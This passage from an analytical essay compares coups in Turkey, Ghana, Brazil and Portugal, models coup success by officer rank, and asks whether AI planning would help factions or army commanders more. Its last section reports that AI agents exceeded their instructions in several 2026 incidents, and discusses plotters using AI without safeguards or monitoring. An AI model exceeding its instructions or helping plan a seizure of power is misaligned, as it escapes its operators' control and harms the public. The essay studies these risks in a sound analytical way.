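Some of this story is still in dispute. Akın Öztürk, a former air force commander whom prosecutors treated as a leader of the attempt, testified that he had shuttled between Akar and the plotters trying to stop the coup, and that Akar never ordered them to stop (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Key coup suspect general says military chief failed to tell putschists*). The centre, run by Turkish exiles close to the Gülen movement, also asks why neither Akar nor Fidan warned the president that evening. The court did not believe Öztürk and sentenced him to life in prison.

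The loss of secrecy probably spoiled a plan that had a better chance of success on its original timetable. At three in the morning, most of the people who went out to face the soldiers would have been asleep, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan might still have been at the holiday hotel that he left before the plotters' men could seize him. The plotters could not wait for another date, as Evren had in 1980, because they thought they would be in prison by morning. Even on the original timetable, though, there is no reason to think that Akar would have been more willing at three than he was at nine, so the plotters would have faced the same contest over who spoke for the army, with fewer people awake to follow it.

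### Ghana: a rising with almost no plan

General Fred Akuffo, Ghana's military ruler in 1979, had taken power in a palace coup the year before. He had promised to hand power to civilians, and elections were due in June. On 15 May a young air force officer, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, led a small uprising against corruption among senior officers. The army's reconnaissance regiment put it down the same day.

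The government then tried Rawlings and six others before a court martial. The public heard him attack Ghana's leaders for corruption and ask the court to spare his men, and he became popular inside and outside the barracks. On the night of 3–4 June, hours before he was due back in court, soldiers broke him out. According to Graphic Online's *Lessons in Ghana’s history*, a lance corporal of the 5th Battalion led them, and they took Rawlings to the national broadcaster. The army commander, Major General Neville Odartey-Wellington, died leading the resistance. *The fourth Ghana coup, 1979* reports that other senior officers joined the rebels, including Lieutenant General Joshua Hamidu, the chief of the defence staff. By the end of the day Akuffo's government had fallen.

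It is hard to say who planned the 4 June rising, or whether anyone did. The Ghana Report's *How 1975, 1976 & 1977 Shaped 4th June 1979 Revolution in Ghana* repeats the claim that the junior ranks acted spontaneously after hearing what Rawlings had said in court. But EAUMF's *May 15, 1979*, a blog post, says that he belonged to an underground group of officers who hoped to unify Africa through a series of coups, and that he told a friend, Lieutenant Boakye Djan, about the May attempt five days in advance. Even if the group existed, the May attempt failed despite its planning, and Rawlings was free to lead that one. The post also says that the court martial had already sentenced him to death, which cannot be right if he was still due to appear on the morning of 4 June.

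Nobody has a reliable figure for how many soldiers knew beforehand. The number may not have mattered much, because a group that breaks open a prison a few hours after deciding to leaves an informer little time to warn anyone.

The plan does not seem to have improved much between 15 May and 4 June, but Rawlings had become famous. By June a soldier in Accra knew who he was and what he wanted, and could guess that other soldiers sympathised. In Singh's terms, the government's trial of Rawlings had already helped soldiers coordinate. Soldiers in Ghana also hardly needed a document to know what a coup looked like. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, notes that Singh draws on ten coups or attempts there between 1967 and 1981. Anderson suspects that countries where coups are normal need a different analysis from those where they are a complete break with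 normal politics.

The fighting fits Singh's theory less well. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book in *Seizing Power*, objects that the theory assumes both sides will put avoiding bloodshed ahead of their own interests and beliefs. Odartey-Wellington and the men who killed him evidently did not put it first. An older explanation, that the soldiers had the weapons and their generals had few defenders, may be enough here.

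The rebels also had very little to plan for after the coup. The election campaign was already under way and a civilian government was ready to take over, so they could rule for three months and leave in September. A group that meant to stay would have needed ministers, a budget and a way to restore discipline. The new ruling council had little of this. It executed eight senior officers, including three former heads of state. Rawlings overthrew the elected government at the end of 1981.

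Yarak, in *Rawlings on the Campus of the University of Ghana, June 4, 1979*, recalls running into Rawlings on the afternoon of the coup, while he was a graduate student doing research in Ghana. Rawlings, now the country's ruler, was among excited students near the vice-chancellor's residence and was evidently not following a timetable.

Better planning might have reduced the fighting, but planning takes time and people, and Rawlings was due in court that morning. Ghana shows that a faction can win without an elaborate plan, though not that plans are useless, since the rising of 15 May was planned just as loosely and failed.

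### Brazil: a president who had to recruit his own generals

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on 30 October 2022, but remained president until the end of the year. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him and seven allies of plotting to keep him in power, and sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison (Courthouse News, *Brazil Supreme Court gives Bolsonaro 27 years for coup plot*, 2025). The conviction became final that November. Bolsonaro denies attempting a coup.

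His circle produced many documents. According to Lawfare, police found a draft decree declaring a state of emergency and a speech for him to give afterwards. Lawfare also mentions a plan for a crisis cabinet. A retired general, Mário Fernandes, wrote a plan to kill Lula, the vice-president-elect and a Supreme Court judge. Fernandes told the court that it was only a record of his own thoughts. Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025) reports that the judges convicted Fernandes and four others in December 2025 and acquitted a sixth defendant.

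The prosecution dated the wider campaign from 2021 to early 2023, but the attempt to bring in the armed forces took only a few weeks at the end of 2022. On 7 December Bolsonaro summoned the commanders to see the draft decree. His adviser Filipe Martins presented and defended it, according to the prosecutor-general's oral argument at the hearing on whether to accept charges against Martins and others (MPF 2025). The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, also remembered one or two meetings at which the justice minister, Anderson Torres, explained the legal side. Torres disputed this, and the court brought the two men face to face to address it, along with the similarity between the 7 December decree and a draft that police had found at Torres's home (Congresso em Foco 2026).

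Freire Gomes and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, told police they had refused, according to The Star's *Former Brazil military chiefs implicate Bolsonaro in coup conspiracy* (2024). Baptista also said that Freire Gomes had threatened to arrest Bolsonaro if he went ahead, as Preto no Branco reports. Freire Gomes later told the court that he had only warned the president about the legal consequences. Baptista testified that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier Santos, had offered his forces. Garnier denied it, but the court convicted him.

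#### Why did the presidency not help more?

As the lawful commander-in-chief, Bolsonaro should have had the advantages of a chain-of-command coup. He could also draw on emergency law, since Brazil's constitution provides for a state of defence and a state of siege. But a president normally commands the army through its commander, and Freire Gomes would not pass the order on. According to Baptista, Freire Gomes also told Bolsonaro that these provisions could not justify what he intended.

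After that refusal, Bolsonaro's supporters had to act as a group of majors would, looking for individual officers who might agree and trying to pressure those who did not. Prosecutors accused several officers of trying to sway the army's High Command, its council of top generals, though this part of the case was weak in places. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that the judges refused to put two of the accused on trial, a colonel and a general who had advised Freire Gomes. The court later acquitted General Estevam Theophilo, who had headed the army's land operations command and would have been the most useful recruit.

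Bolsonaro did not dismiss Freire Gomes, although he had replaced the defence minister and all three service commanders in 2021, as *Timeline of the 2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot* shows. By December 2022 he had only a few weeks left in office. A new commander would have had to risk prison for a president who would soon be unable to protect him, and the other generals would have guessed why Freire Gomes had been dismissed.

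Yoon in South Korea got further because his defence minister and several generals were willing to send troops. Bolsonaro held the same kind of office but could not use the most important link in the chain of command below him. He also had to show the commanders his plan to ask for their help, and after they refused, their testimony helped convict him.

A better decree would probably not have helped. After the meeting of 7 December, Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid sent Freire Gomes a voice message saying that the president had made the decree much shorter, but Freire Gomes did not change his mind.

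It is less certain how close the plan came to happening. Newsday attributes its failure to the army commander's lack of support. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who led the case, thought it failed only because the army and air force chiefs would not join (Brasil de Fato, 2025). Both may well be right, but the court also had to show that this was an attempt and not just talk, which is easier if only two men's refusal stopped it. Luiz Fux, one of the five judges, voted to acquit Bolsonaro, partly because he did not think preparation alone amounted to an attempt. Powell and Thyne would probably leave the December plot out of their list too, since it aimed to keep the chief executive in office and no troops moved.

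### Design, secrecy and consent

| | Planning | Who knew beforehand | Design | Secrecy | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Portugal, March 1974** | A few days, by captains and supporters of Spínola | Unclear | Failed: one regiment went alone | Failed: government troops were waiting | Failed: other units stayed in barracks |
| **Portugal, April 1974** | Three weeks, mainly by Otelo | Nearly 200 knew of the aim, fewer knew the date | Worked, with gaps | Held for the date | Soldiers and sailors refused to fire on the rebels |
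| **Turkey, 2016** | At least a week, by officers and, prosecutors say, civilians | Unknown | Disrupted by the early start | Failed that afternoon | Failed: the chief of staff refused |
| **Ghana, June 1979** | Hours or days, by soldiers from the ranks | Unknown, probably few | Almost none | Barely tested | Won during the day, after fighting |
| **Brazil, 2022** | Weeks for the approach to the commanders, by aides, ministers and a retired general | The inner circle and the service commanders | Detailed on paper, never tested | Lost once the commanders testified | Failed: the army and air force refused |

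The March 1974 attempt is the clearest case of a coup failing because it was badly planned. Brazil's attempt failed because the plotters didn't get the consent they needed, so the rest of their plan was never tested. In Turkey, the loss of secrecy damaged the plan, but the plotters would have met refusal at the top even if the plot had stayed secret.

Let *s* be the chance that the plotters start the coup on their own terms, *d* the chance that their first moves then work, and *c* the chance that enough of the army then goes along with them. Their chance of success is *s* × *d* × *c*, so even a perfect plan, with *d* = 1, cannot raise it above *s* × *c*. If each is one half (an invented figure), they succeed one time in eight, and a perfect plan doubles that to one in four. If *c* is only one in ten, as it may have been in Brazil, and the other two are still one half, a perfect plan also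 doubles their chance, but only from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. The Portuguese planners won and have told the story ever since, so they may give their own plan too much credit. Turkish and Brazilian prosecutors had a reason to make the plots look well organised, because that made the defendants look more guilty. In Ghana, nobody had much to gain by claiming there had been a careful plan, which may be why there is little trace of one.

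The calculation also treats consent as fixed, but the case of the cavalry school at Santarém suggests that it can change. In March the school's officers stayed behind because they could not get ammunition for their tanks. In April a captain from the school, Salgueiro Maia, led its armoured column into the centre of Lisbon, and Caetano surrendered with Maia's troops outside the building. The officers had agreed with the aim in March, but they wanted a plan that gave them some chance of survival. A better plan can win the consent of people like them, whereas Freire Gomes and Akar objected to the aim itself.

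## Do coups from the top succeed more often, and is planning the reason?

About half of recorded coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Powell and Thyne's list contained 475 attempts up to 2017, 235 of them successful, according to Albrecht and colleagues. Powell and Thyne still update the list. On 29 August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger without yet coding its outcome, and they warned users to expect substantial revisions within weeks.

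The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. A rival list by Monty and Donna Marshall has 530 attempts over the same years, of which 210, or 40 per cent, succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which runs from 1945 to early 2026, separates 472 realized coups from 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Its success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Neither figure includes plots that nobody discovered. The familiar "one in two" is therefore the success rate of plotters who acted, a much smaller group than everyone who has planned a coup.

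### Success by rank and by post

Three datasets allow a comparison between coups led from high and low in the army.

| | Singh | Albrecht and colleagues | Eschenauer-Engler and Herre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 1950–2000 | 1950–2017 | 1950–2020 |
| **Coding rule** | Level of the leaders: top, middle or bottom | Whether the leaders held an elite post | Highest rank among the active soldiers leading the attempt |
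| **Sample** | 471 attempts: 156 from the top, 197 from the middle or bottom, 118 with no level | 477 attempts: 191 by elite officers, 286 by others | 474 attempts, with known leaders for 452 |
| **Success** | 51 per cent overall, with lower levels much likelier to fail | 76 per cent for elite officers, 29 per cent for others | Highest for senior officers, 36 per cent for mid-ranking and junior officers, about half for civilians |

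All three sources suggest that coups from the top succeed more often. Rabinowitz reports in The Strategy Bridge that Singh finds a strong correlation between lower-level coups and failure. If about half of all the attempts on Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's list succeeded, the other figures imply a success rate of roughly 60 to 70 percent for senior officers.

The gap is widest in Albrecht and colleagues' data, at 47 percentage points. It is very unlikely to be due to luck, since the margin of error is only about eight points either way if each coup is treated as an independent event.

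The gap doesn't seem to come from elite officers plotting more often in regions where coups are easy, either. Albrecht and colleagues count 181 attempts in sub-Saharan Africa, of which elite officers led about a third, and 62 in Asia, of which they led more than half. If elite officers succeeded 76 per cent of the time everywhere and other officers 29 per cent, we would expect success rates of 45 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 55 per cent in Asia. The actual rates are 46 and 56 per cent. The same calculation comes within about a point of the actual rates for the Americas and for the Middle East and North Africa, but it fails for Europe, which had only 15 attempts. This is roughly what one would expect if an elite post helped about equally in very different countries, though averages can match by accident.

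### Where the datasets disagree

The gap in success rates is smaller when scholars sort coups by the leader's rank than when they sort them by the leader's post. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre classify as senior 51 coups that Albrecht and colleagues count as coups by outsiders, and they classify as middle or junior 22 coups that Albrecht and colleagues count as elite. Generals without a top command or a seat in the government presumably led many of the 51.

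If generals outside the elite do worse than generals who run the army, a general's post matters more than his rank. That would be evidence against skill as the explanation, because a general outside the elite has probably had much the same training in planning as the chief of staff. But the comparison is rough, because Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 coups from Powell and Thyne's list, added 37, and count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days instead of seven.

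Whether factional coups are dying out also depends partly on which team's list one uses. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre find that coups by mid-ranking officers have virtually disappeared since the late 1990s and coups by junior officers since the 1980s, while senior officers have kept attempting at least one a year. According to Albrecht and colleagues, officers outside the elite led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000, a slightly larger share than before. Generals without elite posts, and colonels in armies that have no generals, could explain some of the difference. They could explain all of it only if most of the 51 disputed cases fell after 2000, which seems unlikely.

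A more serious problem is that success can affect who gets recorded as the leader. When Marshall and Marshall cannot clearly identify the leader of a successful coup, they enter the new ruler instead. They list Alphonse Alley as the leader of the 1967 coup in Benin, although Major Maurice Kouandété and Captain Mathieu Kérékou led it and Alley became president afterwards. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre avoid this mistake by looking for the people who acted on the day. But a general who joins once a coup is clearly winning, and then reads out the announcement, may still look like one of its leaders. Senior officers went over to factions during the coups in Greece in 1967 and Ghana in 1979. If that happens often, some coups are recorded as led by senior officers because they succeeded.

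Senior and junior officers also tend to attack different kinds of government. More than half of the coups by senior officers were against military regimes, compared with about a third of those by mid-ranking officers and a quarter of those by junior officers. Replacing the general at the head of a junta with another is a smaller job than overthrowing a monarchy or a ruling party, because most of the government can stay in place. The age of the regime may also matter. Using the Cline Center's data, Baker and colleagues find that regimes had lasted just under six years on average when coups succeeded and more than eleven when they failed. The raw success rates don't adjust for the type or age of the regime.

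### How much of the gap could planning explain?

If a commander's lighter planning burden explained the whole gap in success rates, factions would have to fail mostly because of bad design. This can be quantified with the formula from the previous section, which gives the chance of success as *s* × *d* × *c*, where *s* is the chance of starting on the plotters' own terms, *d* the chance that the first moves work, and *c* the chance that enough of the army goes along.

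If elite officers and factions have the same *s* and *c* and differ only in design, the faction's *d* must be 29/76, or about 38 per cent, of the commander's. Since the commander's *d* cannot exceed 1, the faction's can be at most 0.38. At least six in ten factional attempts that started on time, with the army ready to accept them, would therefore have to fail at the first moves. Among the factional attempts described earlier, only the Portuguese rising of March 1974 looks much like that, and in that case other units also stayed in barracks. Five or six cases chosen for their interest prove little about the full 286, but design seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

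Planning could still explain part of the gap. If the faction's *d* were 0.7 and the commander's 0.9, bringing the faction's design up to the commander's standard would raise the faction's success rate from 29 to 37 per cent. That would be a large improvement for the plotters, but it would close only about a sixth of the gap.

### The other explanations

Command authority explains the gap through *c*, because officers who expect their colleagues to obey the head of the army will tend to obey him too. The gap is wider by post than by rank, which fits this explanation well. But an elite post also brings a planning staff, access to the state's plans and a place in ministers' meetings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of authority from that of planning resources.

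Senior commanders may also know more about their colleagues. A chief of staff has promoted many of the officers whose support he needs, and has seen how they behave when an order is awkward. He can also call the other service chiefs to a meeting about unrest without arousing suspicion, and find out what they think before he commits himself. A major who invites ten battalion commanders to his flat takes most of his risk before he learns what they think.

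Better information can raise a commander's success rate without helping him win more coups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders and factions face the same opportunities, half of which offer a 75 per cent chance of success and half a 25 per cent chance. Neither will act on odds below 50 per cent. A faction cannot tell the good opportunities from the bad, so it treats each as a 50 per cent chance, acts on all of them, and wins half of its attempts. A commander can tell them apart, so he has a better record because he skips the bad ones and wins three quarters of his attempts. For every 100 opportunities, factions carry out 50 successful coups and commanders 37 or 38.

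This is a selection effect, which doesn't require any special power on the day of the coup. The study *coups and regimes* lists two main drivers of coup attempts: capability, meaning the resources and opportunities to succeed, and motive. Officers who judge their capability to be poor may never make an attempt, so they wouldn't appear in the data. Senior officers have another reason to be selective, since they already have a good position to lose. Consulting colleagues can also end a plot before it counts as an attempt. For example, two commanders turned Bolsonaro down in 2022, so his plot would probably not be counted as a failed attempt in any success rate.

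The existing data can do little to separate these explanations. They show a real gap that appears under different coding rules and that senior rank alone probably doesn't explain. Testing selection would require a list of the plots that officers of each rank considered and abandoned. The Cline Center's list of 281 conspiracies is a start, but it probably doesn't include cases where a chief of staff sounded out two colleagues and then dropped the subject. No published dataset records what officers knew about one another or whether they met beforehand.

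No dataset discussed here records who wrote a coup's plan, how good it was, or whether it came from the state's own files. Albrecht and colleagues come closest, since they announced that their data would include the organizational and material resources used in each attempt. That might show which units took part, but not whether they moved under an emergency plan. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre deliberately leave out the planning phase. The claim that planning explains the gap is therefore untested against coup data.

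A link between coup leaders' rank and bloodshed would fit both the authority and the planning explanations, so it would not help tell them apart. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre cite Erica De Bruin's 2019 article *Will There Be Blood?* for a link between the background of coup leaders and the level of violence. If coups by lower-ranking officers are bloodier, the reason could be lack of authority, because more units would resist an order from a captain. Bad planning could produce the same pattern by sending soldiers into defended buildings or leaving two columns to meet by accident.

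### Capozza's threshold

Capozza takes the selection argument much further. In his model, a small group of plotters watches its prospects and acts as soon as they justify "the risk of hanging". The success rate then reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and we can't infer from it how strong the governments are.

A stripped-down version shows why. Let *G* be what the plotters gain if they succeed and *L* what they lose if they fail, both compared with doing nothing. If their chance of success is *p*, acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* to them. This is zero when

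*p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Plotters act only once *p*, their chance of success, reaches that level. If *p* rises gradually, they will act as soon as it reaches the threshold, so every attempt starts with the same chance of success. Across many attempts, the success rate will settle at *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is one half when the prize and the penalty weigh equally. A strong government makes plotters wait longer, perhaps for ever, but those who eventually act have the same odds as plotters elsewhere.

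The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the number of coup attempts at around a dozen a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and at only four or five a year after 2010. Baker and colleagues find that the share of attempts that succeed has stayed fairly stable, though one might expect it to fall if governments had simply become harder to overthrow. Capozza's account would explain this, because plotters with worse prospects would not attempt a coup.

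The formula also turns success rates by rank into statements about what officers have at stake. Elite officers' 76 per cent would mean that they treat failure as about three times as bad as success is good. The 29 per cent for everyone else would mean that they value success at nearly two and a half times the cost of failure. The direction makes sense, because a general who already has influence, a house and a pension gains less from a coup than an unknown captain does. But both may be shot if they fail, and the two ratios differ by a factor of about eight. Differences in stakes probably cannot carry all of that. (Capozza adds that success is highest for the actors with the least firepower. This fits the rank data if he means chiefs behind desks, as opposed to majors with tanks.)

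In his model, the winners purge the losers, so undecided officers hurry to join the side they expect to win instead of letting others take the risk. A reputation for vindictiveness therefore helps plotters, but only if officers expect the plotters to spare their allies. Otherwise officers have little reason to join.

### What cheaper planning would change

Suppose five groups of officers in five countries are considering coups, and each will act as soon as its chance of success reaches 50 per cent. If none of them acted, their chances over the next year would peak at 20, 35, 45, 55 and 70 per cent. The last two groups therefore act when their chances reach 50 per cent, and on average one of the two succeeds.

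Now suppose that better planning gradually adds ten points to every group's chances. The peaks become 30, 45, 55, 65 and 80 per cent, and three groups reach the threshold. Each still acts when its chances reach 50 per cent, so on average one and a half of the three attempts succeed. Attempts and successful coups both rise by half, but the success rate stays at 50 per cent, so somebody who looked only at that rate would conclude that better planning had made no difference.

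The success rate could also change. If planning improved suddenly, a group that had a 45 per cent chance of success would then have 55 per cent and act at those odds, so the success rate would rise until the backlog of plots had cleared. If better planning also made failure safer, for instance by giving the plotters a way out, *L* would fall and they would accept worse odds. There would then be more attempts, but a smaller share would succeed. The rate would also fall if plotters overestimated their plans, because they would act when they believed their chance was 50 per cent but it was really 40.

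Saving time on paperwork has less effect than any of these. Plotters have already spent those hours by the time they decide whether to move, so the time saved doesn't affect that decision. It mainly affects how many groups get as far as having a plan.

### How far can the model be trusted?

In Capozza's model, plotters choose when to act, but many real plotters can't. The Turkish officers of 2016 and the Ghanaian soldiers of June 1979, for instance, had to act before a deadline. The formula can allow for this. If the plotters would lose *A* by doing nothing, they will act once *p* reaches (*L* − *A*)/(*G* + *L*). When arrest would be as bad as a failed coup, *A* equals *L* and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success is worth taking. But this weakens the link between success rates and ambition. Factions may win less often because the police more often force them to act, and better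 planning can't help much once that has happened.

The model also works only if plotters judge their chances correctly, at least on average. The men who ran the Portuguese coup of April 1974 could not agree on theirs. If officers outside the elite win 29 per cent of the time, they may be bold people who accept poor odds or ordinary people who think their odds are much better, and the success rate would be the same either way.

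Some of the facts that Capozza wants to explain are less clear-cut than he suggests. The overall success rate near one half averages rates of 76 and 29 per cent, so it depends on the mix of elite and other officers as well as on anyone's threshold. He describes attempt rates as collapsing, but Baker and colleagues find only a modest downward trend in recent decades. They define coups more broadly and count country-years with at least one attempt instead of individual attempts, which may explain some of the difference.

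They also challenge his claim that sheer numbers add nothing to a coup's strength. Baker and colleagues treat coups with substantial popular participation as strong attacks, and 71 of those 82 (87 per cent) succeeded. Of the 559 that were neither popular nor conspiratorial, 55 per cent succeeded. Crowds may have joined some coups because they were already succeeding, so the difference does not prove that numbers helped. The third group, 198 conspiracies that all failed, is weaker evidence still, because the Cline Center counts conspiracies separately from realized coups and would have counted a successful conspiracy as a realized coup.

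Baker's team and Capozza both build on global games, coordination models in which each player has slightly different, imperfect information about the other side's strength. Laboratory evidence for these models is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite one experimental study that found only limited support for the models' predictions, and another in which people seemed to think only a step or two ahead about what others would do. Officers deciding whether to risk their lives may reason either more carefully or less carefully than laboratory volunteers.

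The two models differ most on what happens when a government becomes easier to overthrow. In Capozza's model, more plotters reach their threshold, so attempts rise but the success rate stays the same. Baker and colleagues assume that plotters attempt a coup whenever the average benefit of a successful one is positive, so the regime's strength affects only whether the attempt succeeds. A weaker government therefore faces the same number of attempts, but more of them succeed. If better planning has the same effect as a weaker government, both models predict that more governments will be overthrown, but only Baker and colleagues' model predicts a higher success rate.

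Baker and colleagues find that regimes with more coup-proofing, the measures governments take to protect themselves from coups, tend to be more vulnerable to them. They suggest that governments adopt these measures because they are already in danger, which would hide any protection the measures give. That would make coup-proofing hard to use as a test, even though it should make coups harder without reducing what plotters stand to gain.

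## Which kind of coup would AI planning help most?

Capozza's model and the one by Baker and colleagues both imply that better planning would bring down more governments, but neither distinguishes a coup led by an army chief from one led by a major. AI planning (using AI systems for military staff officers' work, such as drafting, comparing and revising plans) could help the two very differently, because the major has more planning left to do and the army chief is better placed to get a plan carried out.

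### The case for factions

The head of an army already has a planning staff, so AI planning would mainly help factions. Otelo needed three weeks to write the order for Portugal's coup of April 1974, and the soldiers who broke Rawlings out of prison in Ghana in 1979 had days at most. A system that produced a sound plan in an afternoon would have helped Otelo or those soldiers more than General Evren, who had a general staff and a year to plan.

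But many factions have had good planners. Papadopoulos and Stauffenberg held senior staff posts, and the Portuguese captains had learned to write operations orders in Africa. Sergeants, junior officers and civilians who have never planned anything large would gain most. Other units are also least likely to follow these people, so much of the help would go to plots that would fail anyway.

AI might also help a faction keep its plot secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, contrasts traditional coups, which need "numerous human conspirators", with one that a few people could run using highly advanced AI. The exposure model used earlier gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If each person in the secret has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot (an invented figure), a faction of 35 has a 49 per cent chance of staying hidden. Replacing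 ten of them with AI would raise that to 60 per cent. For an army chief who confides in five colleagues, replacing two of them with AI would raise the chance only from 90 to 94 per cent.

The weak assumption is that ten of the 35 plotters are there to plan. Otelo wrote most of the Portuguese plan himself, although nearly 200 officers knew what the movement intended. Most members of a faction know about the plot because they command troops, and software can't replace a battalion commander as long as his troops are people who obey him. If only three of the 35 are planners, replacing them raises the chance of secrecy from 49 to 52 per cent.

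Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can find and exploit software flaws by itself. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition" for disrupting important digital systems, since a group needs fewer experts. This is a good reason to expect smaller groups to cause more damage, but a weaker reason to expect them to take over a government, because a group that has switched off a ministry's computers still has to persuade the army to accept it as the government.

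### Is an AI system a safer confidant than a colonel?

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. A plotter who discussed his plans with a commercial system would therefore leave a written record on somebody else's computers. He might get answers at first, because some requests connected with a coup look like lawful work in a single conversation, but Forethought points out that misuse can become apparent over many. The police would presumably be as interested in his chat history as they were in the drafts they found in Bolsonaro's circle.

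The system might also stop halfway through a plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty AI models to analyse invented military crises for a lawful staff. A content filter cut off every brief that one model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote for one of the ten crises, and four out of five for another. The text stopped mid-sentence, with no refusal message. Nobody in the exercise had asked for help against his own government, so this is only indirect evidence of how models would treat a plotter, but it suggests that he couldn't count on a finished plan.

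AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, pose a further risk to plotters. In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their instructions. An agent working for plotters might do the same by querying a database or contacting a person they had meant to leave alone, and the plotters might not find out until they were arrested.

The exposure model can include these risks too. Ten human planners with a 2 per cent risk each have a combined 18 per cent chance of exposing the plot, so replacing them with AI helps only if the AI's risk is lower than that. For the army chief who replaces two colleagues, the AI's risk must be below 4 per cent. If the AI had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot, using it would raise the faction's chance of staying hidden from 49 to 54 per cent but lower the commander's from 90 to 85 per cent. A faction may therefore have more reason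 than a commander to take the risk, if it does have ten planners to replace.

Forethought worries that heads of AI companies, heads of state and military leaders could demand access to AI systems without safeguards or monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or national security. If they got it, they could avoid much of the danger that an ordinary customer would face.

### The case for commanders

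AI tools for official planning will increasingly have access to the current information on units that an army chief's staff keeps. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a US Air Force trial of such tools. The Air Force set up the trial so that successful tools could move to the classified networks its officers use. A captain without access to those networks would have to type in what he knew and guess the rest, so the same software would give him a worse plan.

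Some results from MA-Bench are consistent with this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models met 58 per cent of the experts' requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgement that no document contained. If that pattern holds more widely, AI will be most useful to people who already have good documents. The comparison with a faction is loose, though, because a model asked to make a judgement isn't in quite the same position as a captain when the general staff is keeping a fact from him.

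A commander with all this information also has people to analyse it, so Evren's staff would probably have produced much the same plan with AI as without it. But some leaders, such as Yoon, don't dare to use the staff they have. An AI system could have given him a competent plan without his having to explain an unlawful task to staff officers. Leaders like him may gain as much from AI planning as any faction would. It is doubtful, though, that a competent plan would have been enough for Yoon, because his commanders could still have carried out their orders half-heartedly.

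Commanders also gain more because they control much of the state's defence. Forethought argues that if everyone had equally capable AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. For example, a government might use AI to notice that a battalion's exercise makes no sense. Such a warning would do more harm to a faction of majors than to an army chief, if the chief was the one who received it.

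### Factions that already have the state's plan

AI planning would have helped the Greek colonels and the German conspirators less than it would help most factions. Staff officers among them had already done most of the planning, so AI would mainly have saved them a little time.

AI planning might have found mistakes, such as the Berlin conspirators' messages being too long for the teleprinters to send quickly. Anyone could have found that one by checking the machines' speed. Shorter messages would have helped for an hour or two, but Keitel would still have told Fromm on the telephone that Hitler was alive.

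A modern faction with access to a state plan would also have to put it into an AI system. If its members used an official system, the people who administer it might notice. If they used a commercial one, they would be leaking a secret document and exposing themselves to the company's monitoring. A staff officer in the plot can read the plan at his desk without needing an excuse, because he does so every week. AI could easily be the riskier option for such a group.

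A faction without access to the plan could ask AI to write a similar one, but the army would not have rehearsed it, and duty officers would not recognise the order to activate it.

### Putting numbers on the argument

The table applies the earlier formula to a sound plan (*d*), secrecy (*s*) and the army's compliance (*c*). All the starting values are invented. The last two columns show the results if AI raises *d* to 0.95, and if something else raises *c* to 0.95 while *d* stays the same.

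| | *d* × *s* × *c* | Chance of success | Better plan (*d* = 0.95) | Better compliance (*c* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commander** | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| **Faction** | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| **Faction with a state plan** | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Better planning raises the ordinary faction's chance of success by nine percentage points and the commander's by three. This nearly doubles the faction's chance, but the faction is still less than a third as likely to succeed as the commander. Better compliance would raise the commander's chance by 20 points, about six times as much as better planning does.

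(The chances of success are lower than the 76 and 29 per cent that Albrecht and colleagues recorded for elite officers and others, partly because the table includes plots that somebody exposes before they start. Leaving out the secrecy term gives 63 and 20 per cent, so the invented values are still somewhat pessimistic for both.)

How far can one trust the ranking? The gain from a better plan is

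(0.95 − *d*) × *s* × *c*.

For the commander, *s* × *c* is 0.63, and for the faction it is 0.20. Any given improvement in planning is therefore worth about three times as much to the commander, because his plan is more likely to stay secret and his troops are more likely to follow it. The faction gains more overall only because its plan has nine times as much room for improvement, 0.45 against 0.05. Changing one assumption at a time, the commander would gain more in any of these cases:

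- His own plan starts below about 0.81. At 0.7 he would gain 16 points.
- The faction's plan starts above about 0.79. With the state plan in the table, at 0.8, the two gains are almost equal.
- The faction's compliance term is below 0.14. Hardly anyone would follow it, so a good plan would mostly go to waste.
- AI raises the faction's plan only to 0.65 or less, perhaps because the faction has poor information to give it.

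The last of these exceptions seems the most realistic, since the table assumes that both groups end up with equally good plans even though one has access to the army's own data. The exception for a commander with a bad plan is weaker than it looks. Leaders such as Yoon planned badly partly because they couldn't rely on their subordinates, so a bad plan (low *d*) tends to come with low compliance (low *c*). If the commander's compliance term is 0.3 and his plan starts at 0.7, he gains about seven points, which is again less than the faction's nine.

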